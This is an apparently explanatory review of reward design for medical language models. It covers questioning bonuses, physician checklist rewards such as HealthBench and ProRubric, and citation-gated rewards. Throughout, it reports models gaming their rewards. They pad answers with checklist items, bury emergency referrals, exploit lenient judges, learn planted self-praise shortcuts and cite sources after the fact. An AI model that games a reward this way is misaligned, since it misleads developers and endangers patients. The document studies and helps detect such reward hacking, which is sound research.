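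### Setting the price of a question

The anticoagulant task shows what the weight does. Too little of the drug leaves a patient at risk of a clot, and too much can cause bleeding. A useful question here reduces entropy by about 0.33 nats, so its bonus covers the charge of 0.03 once λ exceeds about 0.09. Each row below comes from a single training run:

| λ | Bonus per useful question | Bonus minus charge | Average questions | Cases with one question | Overall value |
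|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.030 | 1.40 | 91% | −0.012 |
| 0.03 | 0.010 | −0.020 | 1.24 | 93% | −0.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.033 | +0.003 | 2.67 | 62% | −0.036 |
| 0.2 | 0.066 | +0.036 | 4.10 | 31% | −0.091 |

Much as the arithmetic predicts, the model asks too few questions when the bonus is smaller than the charge and too many when it is about twice as large. Murphy and Saenz describe 0.1 as the best-calibrated setting because its average of 2.67 questions is close to the best policy's 2.77. But if 62% of consultations contained one question, the others must have averaged more than five, and there are only six findings to ask about. So the average is close mainly because consultations that were too short offset others that were too long.

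Better questioning also didn't raise the overall value. The untrained model scored −0.022, higher than the policy trained with a weight of 0.1. There was little to gain in this task, since the best policy beats one that gives everyone the same treatment by only 0.075, compared with 0.161 in diagnostics.

Asking less can appear to help high-risk patients. Among the six test patients with a high risk of clotting, the average value rose from 0.396 before training to 0.627 with the outcome reward and 0.825 with a weight of 0.03, the setting with the fewest questions. The policy had learned to treat aggressively without checking much, which suits patients who need strong treatment. The published averages imply that the value for the other 54 patients fell from about −0.07 to −0.08 with the outcome reward and −0.10 with a weight of 0.03, even though the policy asked fewer questions. A developer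 who looked only at the high-risk patients would have concluded that training made the model safer.

### How reinforcement learning wears away careful habits

Supervised fine-tuning can teach careful questioning before the outcome reward has a chance to discourage it. Murphy and Saenz tested this on medication refills by first training the model on example consultations. Seven of the 60 test cases were high-risk, and each row is one run:

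| Training | Overall value | High-risk value | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.386 | 0.151 | 2.2 |
| Examples only | 0.318 | 0.195 | 2.8 |
| Examples, then outcome reward | 0.431 | 0.032 | 1.3 |
| Examples, then outcome reward and information bonus | 0.415 | 0.043 | 1.6 |

Training on the examples made the model ask more questions and improved its high-risk results, but reinforcement learning removed both gains. Reinforcement learning produced the two highest overall scores but left the high-risk value well below that of the untrained model. The information bonus only delayed the decline. At an early checkpoint (a saved version of the model), the high-risk value was 0.205 with the bonus and −0.007 without it, but the two values later converged.

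Some of the rise in overall value was a real improvement. Murphy and Saenz blame the low overall score after the examples mainly on over-investigation of harmless cases. But the extra 0.6 questions per case account for only about 0.02 of the 0.07 drop, so the examples must also have made some decisions worse. Reinforcement learning corrected those decisions for ordinary patients but made results worse for high-risk ones.

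Scoring only the best of 12 attempts at each case would have missed the damage, because in all seven high-risk cases at least one attempt still came close to the best policy after reinforcement learning. If each attempt has only a 20% chance of success, at least one of 12 will succeed 93% of the time. A patient gets one consultation, so the average attempt matters much more than the best one.

The last experiment started from a model whose examples had too few emergencies. When Murphy and Saenz removed every high-risk example from the diagnostics data, the model never chose emergency treatment. That left nothing to reinforce, so they attempted a repair only on a milder version that kept 30% of those examples. That model chose emergency treatment in 21% of its attempts. They tested the repair on 200 cases, of which 14 were high-risk:

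| Training | Overall value | High-risk value | High-risk cases near best | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased examples only | 0.337 | −0.285 | 14 of 14 | 3.0 |
| Then outcome reward and information bonus | 0.236 | 0.092 | 2 of 14 | 2.2 |
| Then separate phases | 0.292 | 0.040 | 5 of 14 | 4.3 |

The biased model had a good overall score despite doing badly on a typical emergency. Both methods made results in those emergencies less bad on average, but they also made the best response much rarer. After training with the information bonus, the policy asked only 1.4 questions per high-risk case, and its value in those cases was about 0.13 before question penalties. In the abdominal emergency, admission was worth 0.20 and emergency treatment 0.95, so the policy had probably learned to choose a middling action more often and avoid the worst ones.

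This time the overall value fell while the high-risk value rose, the reverse of what happened with refills. Training with separate phases had a different drawback, because the policy asked more questions than before and the share of harmless cases in which it came close to the best policy fell from 92% to 16%.

The biased model could already produce a nearly perfect consultation for every emergency in the test, but reinforcement learning did not make that behavior reliable. Murphy and Saenz suggest, but did not test, adding examples of the missing emergencies, giving high-risk cases more weight in training, or rewarding performance on them separately.

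## Rewards from physician-written checklists

A rubric reward scores an answer against a doctor's list of what it should do and what it should avoid. If a person types "my chest hurts, what should I do?", the list might say that the answer should tell them to call an ambulance and should not suggest waiting to see what happens. A list is useful here because the answer needs to get several things right at once, and no single reference answer covers them all. Murphy and Saenz didn't need one because they had written the simulator and could calculate the best action for every patient. Med-PRM checks each step of the reasoning against guideline text, whereas the judge in a rubric reward usually reads only the finished answer.

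The best-known medical checklists belong to *HealthBench*, which Arora, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2025. It has 5,000 conversations about health and 48,562 criteria, written by 262 physicians. Most criteria apply to a single conversation. Each carries points, which are positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it should avoid. A language model judges which criteria the answer meets, and the score is

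points of all criteria met ÷ total positive points

Suppose the checklist for the man with chest pain gives 10 points for telling him to call an ambulance, 5 for asking whether the pain runs through to his back, and −6 for suggesting an antacid first. An answer that suggests an antacid first and then tells him to call an ambulance, without asking about his back, scores (10 − 6)/15, or about 0.27.

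HealthBench also has 34 consensus criteria that recur across many conversations, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. Arora and colleagues used these criteria to compare their judge, GPT-4.1, with physicians. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-4.1 scored 0.71 against the physicians' verdicts, and the average physician scored 0.65 against other physicians' verdicts. The judge therefore agrees with physicians at least as well as they agree with each other, but physicians often disagree.

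### A test and a training signal

Arora and colleagues built HealthBench as a test, so developers can use it to grade models trained with any reward, including the citation-trained model in the next section. When the same kind of checklist supplies the reward, training reinforces whatever raises the score, including habits that no physician thought to forbid.

Physicians also write few of the checklists that developers use for training. The checklists in RubricHub, a large public collection, are generated automatically. The two studies of reward hacking described below trained models on RubricHub and tested them on HealthBench, so they show what happens when a model optimizes checklists like these, but not whether physicians would have written better ones.

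### Health-SCORE

In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) tried to make physicians' work reusable. They used an embedding model to group HealthBench's criteria for health-data tasks by meaning. For example, a criterion against inventing a laboratory result and one against changing a patient's details both require the answer to stick to the evidence. Experts then revised the groups, leaving 29 general criteria. Two experts checked 500 of the assignments and agreed on 95%.

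For each question, a language model selects the relevant criteria. A judge then gives +1 for each desirable criterion that the answer meets, −1 for each undesirable criterion it meets, and 0 otherwise. The reward is the average of these scores, and training uses standard GRPO.

Yang and colleagues report that, on HealthBench's original criteria, models trained on the 29 criteria scored higher than models trained on generic criteria or on checklists that GPT-4.1 wrote for each question, and nearly as high as models trained on the physicians' own checklists. They found the same pattern on CSEDB, a Chinese collection with a different set of criteria for safety and effectiveness. The CSEDB result is the best evidence for the method because the 29 criteria were chosen without using CSEDB.

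The selection step was essential. On new conversations about health data, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.345 with selected criteria and 0.051 with all 29. GPT-5, which received the criteria only in its prompt, scored 0.597 with selection and 0.486 without. So a model's HealthBench score can depend a good deal on whether it is told what to include, even when its medical knowledge stays the same.

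Every selected criterion has the same weight in training, so failing to send someone to hospital lowers the reward no more than leaving out a heading. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that a policy could learn stock phrases and needless disclaimers. Their models' answers didn't get longer, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out either problem.

A judge also has to read every answer during training, which is expensive. In *Multidimensional Rubric-oriented Reward Model Learning via Geometric Projection Reference Constraints*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the judge with a reward model that scores each aspect of quality separately. They report a HealthBench score of 62.7 for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, 45% higher than the original model's score. But a high checklist score is good evidence only if checklist scores track the quality of the answers.

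### Higher scores and worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested whether it does. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters on RubricHub's medical checklists, and calculated the reward with HealthBench's scoring formula.

They then graded the models in two ways. *Coverage* is the ordinary HealthBench score, which uses each conversation's own criteria. *Appropriateness* is the score on the consensus criteria. Physicians wrote both sets of criteria, and neither appeared in training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged the models' responses against both.

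For the smaller model, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0 and dropped in all three training runs. The larger model's appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. When the researchers repeated the runs and saved the smaller model every 50 steps, its appropriateness had already fallen from 55.8 to 35.9 by the first checkpoint.

The average answer grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. When a test user wrote only "My baby has a fever," the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both criteria for the case. One required a referral brief and direct enough not to distract the parent from seeking care. The other required the answer to ask for missing details or explain what to do in each likely situation. Another answer didn't advise calling 911 until after 2,165 characters.

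The researchers also had two judges compare answers without a checklist. Each judge read the question and two anonymous answers in both orders. Excluding ties and verdicts that changed with the order, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 66% of medical pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 94%. The 66% figure varied widely between training runs, but both judges favored the model with the lower checklist score.

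No clinician graded these answers. On the same scale as before, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's agreement with physicians was 0.62 on the consensus criteria, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. On criteria about complex responses, it was 0.45 versus 0.57. The exact size of the drop is therefore uncertain, but judge errors are unlikely to explain a 28-point drop that two other judges also detected.

### Making up for a missed referral

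When a reward adds up checklist points, an answer can make up for missing a difficult criterion by meeting several easy ones. Suppose a checklist gives 10 points for an emergency referral and 3 points for each of eight easy items, such as advice to rest and drink water. An answer that meets all eight easy items but leaves out the referral scores 24 out of 34, while a safer answer with the referral and two easy items scores only 16.

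The criteria could instead form groups that earn all of their points or none. Put the referral with the two easy items from the second answer, and put the other six items together:

| Answer | Separate criteria | Two groups |
|---|---|---|
| All eight easy items, no referral | 24/34 | 18/34 |
| Referral and two easy items | 16/34 | 16/34 |
| Referral and all eight easy items, with the referral buried | 34/34 | 34/34 |

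Grouping reduces the first answer's lead from eight points to two. It doesn't address the buried referral, because no criterion specifies where the referral should appear.

Grouping can even strengthen the incentive to include easy items. If a policy meets each of the other five items in the easy group 90% of the time, independently of the rest, it meets all five 59% of the time. Raising the chance of meeting the sixth item by one percentage point then adds about 0.31 points to the expected score out of 100, compared with 0.09 when the items are scored separately. The effect of grouping depends heavily on which items are grouped together.

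### Editing answers before training

The researchers also looked for these incentives directly. They took the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions, edited them in ways that resembled the trained model's habits, and measured the change in reward on a scale of 0 to 100. "Grouped" means that the original criteria had to hold together, and ProRubric is the researchers' proposed reward, described below:

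| Edit | Separate criteria | Grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the general topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

With separate criteria, a policy gains far more from inserting a medical term than it loses from deleting the key advice. Adding relevant but unrequested material earned even more, at 22.7 points. A developer could run this test before training.

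The grouped rewards give less credit for name-dropping, but they also hardly penalize deleting the key advice, possibly because a group that has already failed cannot lose more points.

### What else could explain the fall

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests several other explanations. Each row below describes one change to the training of the 4-billion-parameter model. The main runs left out GRPO's usual KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting from the original.

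| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Separate criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Half the maximum length | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| New weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Weak KL penalty (0.01) | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| Strong KL penalty (0.04) | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |

Shortening the answers by 42% barely improved appropriateness, so the researchers conclude that length didn't cause the drop in appropriateness. This slightly overstates the result, because the shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's. The strong KL penalty restored both length and appropriateness, but mostly by preventing the policy from learning.

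The new weights tripled the value of critical criteria and removed credit for formatting and duplicates. In the worked example, tripling the referral's points would put the safer answer ahead, 36/54 to 24/54, but the new weights made no difference in training. An answer that includes everything on the checklist gets full marks under any positive weights, so this result suggests that the policy's main fault was often burying the right advice among other material.

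Different judges ranked the finished models in nearly the same order. With GPT-5.6-luna as the judge, the appropriateness score fell from 33.7 before training to 14.4 after. With a Doubao judge, from the same model family as the training judge, it fell less, from 78.0 to 69.8. After training, the Doubao judge accepted about 45% of the physicians' criteria that DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected in the same answers, up from 27.5% before. The trained model may therefore have learned to satisfy a lenient judge. The researchers used the same training judge in every run, so their experiments can't rule that out.

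The training data did not cause ProRubric's low appropriateness either. Supervised fine-tuning on RubricHub's released answers raised appropriateness to 66.3. Each of those answers had the highest checklist score out of six attempts, so choosing answers by checklist did no visible harm when a model only imitated the selected answers. The fine-tuned model's HealthBench score was about as high as ProRubric's, and its appropriateness was far higher. However, its accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 65.2% to 59.5%.

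### Grouping the criteria

The proposed fix, ProRubric, reorganizes each checklist before training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro sorts the criteria into two to five groups, rewrites each group as a paragraph, and gives each group a condition that makes the whole group fail. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets everything in the paragraph and avoids the failure condition.

For example, one user has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The original checklist has 32 criteria, and ProRubric turns them into four groups:

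- recognizing the emergency (59 points);
- explaining the possible causes (118 points);
- describing the examination and tests (36 points);
- communicating clearly (20 points).

An answer fails the first group if it doesn't recommend urgent evaluation. But it still scores 174/233, or 0.75, if it passes the other three groups, while an answer that passes only the first group scores 0.25.

ProRubric raised appropriateness to 36.8 and coverage to 35.0. Other ways of combining the criteria worked about as well:

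| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Separate criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Original wording, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Original wording, one overall score from the judge | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric without most failure conditions | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for each group | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

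The improvement therefore doesn't depend on strict all-or-nothing scoring. In all of these rewards, no criterion earns points on its own. With a single group, about two thirds of the sets of answers that GRPO compared got identical rewards and so provided no training signal.

ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points that ordinary training had lost, which left the model 17.3 points below its starting point. The researchers give two reasons for the remaining gap. First, the untrained model's short, cautious answers score well for appropriateness but miss most of the checklist items, so some of the gap is a trade-off between appropriateness and coverage. Second, ProRubric still adds up the points from different groups, so extra material can still raise the score. After ProRubric training, the model's answers averaged 9,800 characters, more than three times their original length. The researchers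 think the model still drifts in the same direction as under ordinary training, but loses fewer points because the added material has more substance.

In comparisons without a checklist, DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked ProRubric's answers over the untrained model's in about two thirds of the decided medical pairs, but GPT-5.6-luna picked the untrained model's in 80%. So there is clear evidence that ProRubric improves on a plain sum, but not that it improves on the untrained model.

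Combining ProRubric with a weak KL penalty gave a better balance, with appropriateness at 48.0, coverage at 30.5 and answers of about 4,900 characters. That model gained nearly four points of coverage but lost six points of appropriateness.

### Weak judges and incomplete checklists

A few months earlier, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had found a similar reversal and explained it differently in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They distinguished errors by a weak judge, which may credit a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, from gaps in the checklist, which may leave out something important even when the judge applies it correctly.

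To measure the first fault, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model twice, once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the results. On medical answers from the untrained model, GPT-4o-mini matched the panel's majority verdict on 83% of criteria and GPT-OSS-120B matched it on 92%.

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues identified the criteria for which the policy had just started to earn credit. They calculated

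exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel models reject ÷ weight of all new credits

On medical questions, this rate rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277. The policy trained with the stronger judge reached 0.319 and stayed close to that score. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak judge at about the same rate.

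The judges made three kinds of mistake about equally often. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, treated an implied point as if it had been stated, or accepted a related point in place of the right one. For example, a judge might accept "see a doctor if you're worried" when the criterion was advice to call an ambulance immediately.

The second fault appeared even with the stronger judge. When the panel models used the checklist, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of medical questions. When they compared answers without it, they preferred the original on 78.4%. Their average ratings, on a scale of 1 to 7, show what had changed:

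| Quality | Original | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Mahmoud and colleagues blame the checklist criteria. About 90% of the points are for including something in the answer, and only 9% are for avoiding an error or other fault. During training, the share of inclusion points earned rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of points earned for avoiding faults fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Longer answers met more criteria but also contained more false claims.

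In the comparison without a checklist, the judges had instructions to mark a long answer with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. This is sensible in medicine, but it favors the original model's style. The team also trained each version only once, and their evidence about the checklists' content is correlational.

### Which explanation fits best

Weak judges, one of the three explanations, account for only part of the decline. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weaker judge and by 0.95 with the stronger one. If weak judges were the only cause, a strong judge would have prevented the decline.

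Grouping the existing criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points that the plain sum had lost, and the improvement appeared at both model sizes. This is good evidence that missing criteria don't explain the whole loss, because only the way of combining the criteria changed.

If adding up separate criteria were the whole problem, then changing how they combine should restore the model's original appropriateness. It didn't, and a further experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* suggests that missing criteria explain part of the remainder. The researchers added one criterion to every checklist, which asked the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking:

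| Reward | Without the new criterion | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate criteria | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |

Adding this criterion to the plain sum helped almost as much as grouping did, and the two changes together worked better than either alone. Some improvement was expected, since the criterion resembles what the appropriateness test measures, and the researchers don't count it as part of ProRubric. The criterion is also hard to apply. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed a sample of the untrained model's answers that the training judge had failed on this criterion, and found 52% of those verdicts unwarranted.

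The evidence therefore favors a combination of causes. The effect of adding up separate criteria has the strongest experimental support in medicine, but even the version with both changes remained 11 points below the untrained model. The result for a judge's overall score is harder to interpret than the grouping result. A judge who gives one score can mark an answer down for faults that the checklist doesn't mention, so some of the benefit may come from filling gaps in the checklist.

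A developer who trains on checklists should at least include criteria that penalize burying urgent advice, and should test the trained model on a different kind of criteria. A rising HealthBench score would not have revealed the problem in either study.

### Planting a bias in the judge

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly when hacking starts or which weakness in the judge caused it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a testbed called CHERRL in which they plant the weakness themselves. One judge scores the answer against its checklist, and another looks for a chosen feature, such as a phrase that wishes the user well. The reward is

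checklist score + 0.5 if the feature is present

Because the two parts are separate, the researchers can see when the policy starts to optimize for the bonus. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on HealthBench and marked the start of reward hacking as the step where the bonus had clearly raised the reward and the feature had become common in high-scoring answers.

The odds ratio in the next table measures how closely the feature was associated with good answers during the first 60 steps. A value of 1 means no association, and a lower value means that the feature was more common in poor answers. The last column gives the step at which an automated detector placed the start of hacking:

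| Planted preference | Odds ratio | Start of hacking | HealthBench score after training | Detector's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 47.4 | |
| Good wishes | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 | 75 |
| Certain words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 | 86 |
| Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 | 454 |

The untrained model scored 42.8, so the policy that learned to praise its own answers ended up worse than it began. The other two policies improved, but less than with clean training. The model did not learn a fourth bias, toward a particular layout, on HealthBench, probably because it seldom produced that layout by chance.

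Policies learned a shortcut sooner when it already tended to appear in good answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that ordinary training reinforces the shortcut along with the good advice around it. The evidence for this pattern comes from six runs, three on HealthBench and three on a general instruction-following dataset. If the pattern holds more widely, extra medical detail would be an easy shortcut to learn, because thorough answers often contain more detail than careless ones.

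The detector is a language-model agent that reads the training logs. It receives the questions, checklists, answers and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compares early answers with late ones, proposes a shortcut, counts how often it occurs, and narrows down when it became common. Across all six runs, the best version's estimates of when hacking began fell outside the plausible range by a total of only 11 steps. Two simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed all three HealthBench runs.

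Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no judge. They have the policy write answers with the checklist in its prompt, then measure how much less probable those answers become when the checklist is removed. This gap should shrink as the policy learns to meet the checklist's criteria without seeing it. In training with the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the panel score's peak, while the training reward kept rising almost to the end.

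A developer could use that signal to decide when to stop training with a weak judge, but it would probably miss faults in the checklist itself, because it measures progress toward answers written to satisfy that checklist. Wang and colleagues' detector could in principle detect that answers are getting longer and that urgent advice is appearing later in them. But they tested it only on runs with one planted bias, and a habit that develops gradually from thousands of slightly incomplete checklists may be much harder to separate from real improvement.

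## Rewarding answers only when their citations hold

A checklist can list the facts an answer should include, but it can't cover every false statement a model might add. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, checklist training made answers more complete but less accurate. Another approach requires the model to cite a source for every claim and rewards a correct answer only if the sources support the claims. This kind of condition is called a *gate*.

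In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) built a gated reward for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that searches before it answers. (They are not the Chen and colleagues who trained HuatuoGPT-o1.) The model can search clinical guidelines and drug labels, a knowledge graph of medical terms and drugs, and PubMed, an index of biomedical research. It then writes a final answer and an evidence summary in which every claim must cite a numbered search result. The test questions come from MedQA and three similar collections, which cover treatment, drugs and basic science as well as diagnosis, so the results are not specific to diagnosis.

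### How the gate checks a claim

An *entailment model* takes two texts and estimates the probability that the first establishes the second. Suppose the policy is diagnosing the man with the torn aorta and retrieves the passage in Gulati and colleagues' guideline about abrupt pain, unequal pulses and a widened X-ray shadow. The claim "these three findings together make dissection likely" might score 0.95 against that passage. The claim "a CT scan can confirm dissection" is true, but it might score only 0.05 because the passage doesn't mention CT.

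Each claim gets the highest score of any passage it cites, or zero if it cites nothing. The summary's support score is the average of its claim scores if they are all above 0.7, and −0.5 otherwise, so well-supported claims can't make up for an invented one.

On 200 annotated pairs, this threshold caught 84% of the unsupported claims, and about one in eight of the claims it flagged were supported. The entailment model compares a claim with one passage at a time, so it may reject a claim that correctly combines two passages. It may also be too strict about ordinary clinical inference, as Chen and colleagues found with GPT-5.5, which they used as a judge in testing. For example, if a label advises against a drug when kidney function is below 30, a doctor would conclude that a patient at 72 needs no change of dose. Physicians accepted 82% of such one-step inferences, while GPT-5.5 accepted 68%.

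The full reward is

correct × gate + 0.5 × support + 0.2 × relevance − 0.1 × (searches ÷ 8)

Correct is either 1 or 0. The gate is 1 if the support score is positive and 0 otherwise. Relevance is the share of searches that returned a passage close in meaning to the query. The last term discourages the policy from collecting passages until one happens to support its claim.

### More right answers with less support

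Training began with supervised fine-tuning on 38,000 example searches, all of which had led to right answers with well-supported claims. GRPO followed, with either a plain outcome reward or the gated one. GPT-5.5, which played no part in the reward, then judged the models' claims on 800 questions. The last column measures how well the claims matched a list that three physicians had written for each question, on a scale of 0 to 100:

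| Training | Right answers (%) | Unsupported claims (%) | Match with physicians' claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 69.6 | 16.5 | 65.1 |
| Then outcome reward | 74.6 | 31.8 | 58.7 |
| Then gated reward | 75.1 | 4.7 | 82.6 |
| Gated reward, without the gate | 75.0 | 12.8 | 74.2 |
| Gated reward, without gate or support term | 74.8 | 28.5 | 61.3 |
| GPT-4o with the same search tools | 84.3 | 8.8 | 79.2 |

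The outcome reward made the model right more often but nearly doubled the share of unsupported claims. When a model can already answer from memory, reading what it retrieves earns no extra reward. In one example, the outcome-trained model correctly recommended metformin with empagliflozin for a man with diabetes and a previous heart attack. It searched once, and only one of its three claims came from the result. It also wrote that empagliflozin had cut major cardiovascular events by 38% in a trial, but the actual reduction was 14%, and 38% was the reduction in cardiovascular deaths. The gated model gave the same recommendation, but it had looked up the trial and reported the 38% correctly.

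Chen and colleagues call the share of unsupported claims a "fabrication rate". The name may overstate the problem, because the measure also counts true claims that lack a citation. Between 72% and 98% of claims had a citation, depending on the model, so missing citations could account for much of the 31.8% rate.

The pattern also holds in a larger model, with 14 billion parameters, where 15.2% of claims were unsupported after supervised fine-tuning, 30.5% with the outcome reward and 4.3% with the gated reward. Two physicians checked 300 cited claims and agreed with GPT-5.5's judgments on 91% of them. Outside medicine, *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) also reports that outcome rewards don't penalize shortcuts and invented facts in models that search.

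### When a wrong answer earns more than a right one

Suppose the policy makes three searches, all relevant, about the man with the torn aorta. These add 0.16 to the reward after the charge for searching. If the supported claims score 0.9 on average, three possible answers earn:

| Answer | With the gate | Without the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Aortic dissection, all claims supported | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Aortic dissection, one claim unsupported | −0.09 | 0.91 |
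| Heart attack, all claims supported | 0.61 | 0.61 |

With the gate, the wrong diagnosis earns 0.70 more than the right diagnosis with one unsupported claim. The claims given for the wrong diagnosis could be true statements about troponin that don't support it, because the reward doesn't check whether the claims lead to the answer. If even one claim fails, a right diagnosis earns no more than a wrong one.

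One argument for this ordering is that a doctor can follow the citations behind "heart attack" and notice that they don't rule out a torn aorta, but an invented figure has no source for her to follow. The ordering may suit a research assistant whose readers have time to check, but few clinicians would want it for this man. The unsupported claim might be the true one about CT, and the diagnosis beside it would send him for the right treatment. "Heart attack" could lead to drugs that kill him, and accurate citations might make that diagnosis more convincing.

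The effect on training depends on the other answers in the GRPO group. If the group contains these three, their advantages are +1.29, −1.15 and −0.14, so training mildly discourages the wrong diagnosis. On a harder case, the policy may never produce a correct diagnosis with full support. If two answers name the dissection but include an unsupported claim, and two name a heart attack with full support, the wrong diagnosis gets an advantage of +1 and the correct one gets −1.

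In the ablation, the gate did not reduce average accuracy (75.1% with it, 75.0% without), but exam averages could hide a loss confined to emergencies. The support term alone achieved about two thirds of the reduction in unsupported claims, from 28.5% to 12.8%, and the gate achieved the rest. A developer could also try a softer gate that keeps part of the credit for a right answer. At these weights, it would have to keep more than 0.70 of the point to score the imperfect dissection answer above the heart attack answer.

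### Cited support and actual reasons

A cited passage can support a claim even if the model didn't use it to reach its answer. A model that recognizes a torn aorta from memory can search for a passage that agrees, cite it and receive the full reward. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalization, and estimate that up to 57% of citations in their experiments were unfaithful in this sense. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that inputs and outputs alone aren't enough to determine whether a model used a source, and examines the model's internal computations instead. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their reward enforces only that the cited passage supports the claim.

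Chen and colleagues replaced every search result with results for a different question. The gated model's accuracy fell by 17 points, to 58.5%, and the outcome-trained model's fell by 5, to 69.4%. The exact drops are uncertain because the starting accuracies seem to be averages over the full test collections, while the altered runs covered 800 questions. But both models were tested on the same 800 questions with irrelevant evidence, and the gated model scored 11 points lower, which suggests that it relies much more on the search results.

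That reliance is a weakness when a search fails. With empty search results, the gated model was right 54.6% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the outcome-trained model. Ideally, a model would report that its evidence was useless, as the prompt instructs, but the reward doesn't encourage this because a summary with no claims gets the same −0.5 support score as one with an invented claim.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested individual citations outside medicine. In one case, a model named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then pasted four words of its answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. This time the model cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still available.

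They compared an untrained Qwen model with three search models that other teams had trained from it, mainly by rewarding right answers. The untrained model's citations moved to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions about Wikipedia articles, and for 3% on a set about web pages. Training changed these rates by less than 5 percentage points. The only clear change was in one model, which did 3 points worse on the web pages. The experiment would probably have detected a change of 7 points or more.

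Neither study found that rewarding right answers improves citations, but only Chen and colleagues found that it made support much worse. Differences between the tests could explain this. Khan and Bhuyan supplied the passages, so the models never chose what to search for. They also discarded any answer with an uncited sentence, which would have hidden one of the faults that Chen and colleagues counted. And a model that cites the cartoon may be following the instruction to answer from the passages, since its words now appear there. Khan and Bhuyan suggest penalizing citations that move in this way, but they haven't trained a model with such a penalty.

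### What the gate lets through

A summary with one trivial claim can earn more reward than a summary with several useful ones. For example, "Injured heart muscle releases troponin" is easy to support but does little to distinguish a heart attack from a torn aorta. Because the support score is an average over claims, a summary whose only claim is of this kind and scores 0.98 earns 0.49 from the support term, while a summary with four useful claims that each score 0.85 earns 0.43.

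The gated model doesn't seem to have relied on this, since its claims matched the physicians' lists far better than the other versions' did. Chen and colleagues also looked for three related exploits:

- The policy could write searches that repeat its intended answer. The similarity between searches and answers was 0.41, against 0.38 after supervised fine-tuning.
- It could become vague. Its sentences contained 2.3 specific medical terms on average, against 2.1 with the outcome reward.
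- It could copy passages. The overlap in wording was 0.34, against 0.31 after supervised fine-tuning.

These checks suggest that the model was not using crude exploits, but none of them would catch the troponin claim, because it is specific and in the model's own words. When Chen and colleagues doubled the weight on support, the model began to hedge and its accuracy fell to 74.1%.

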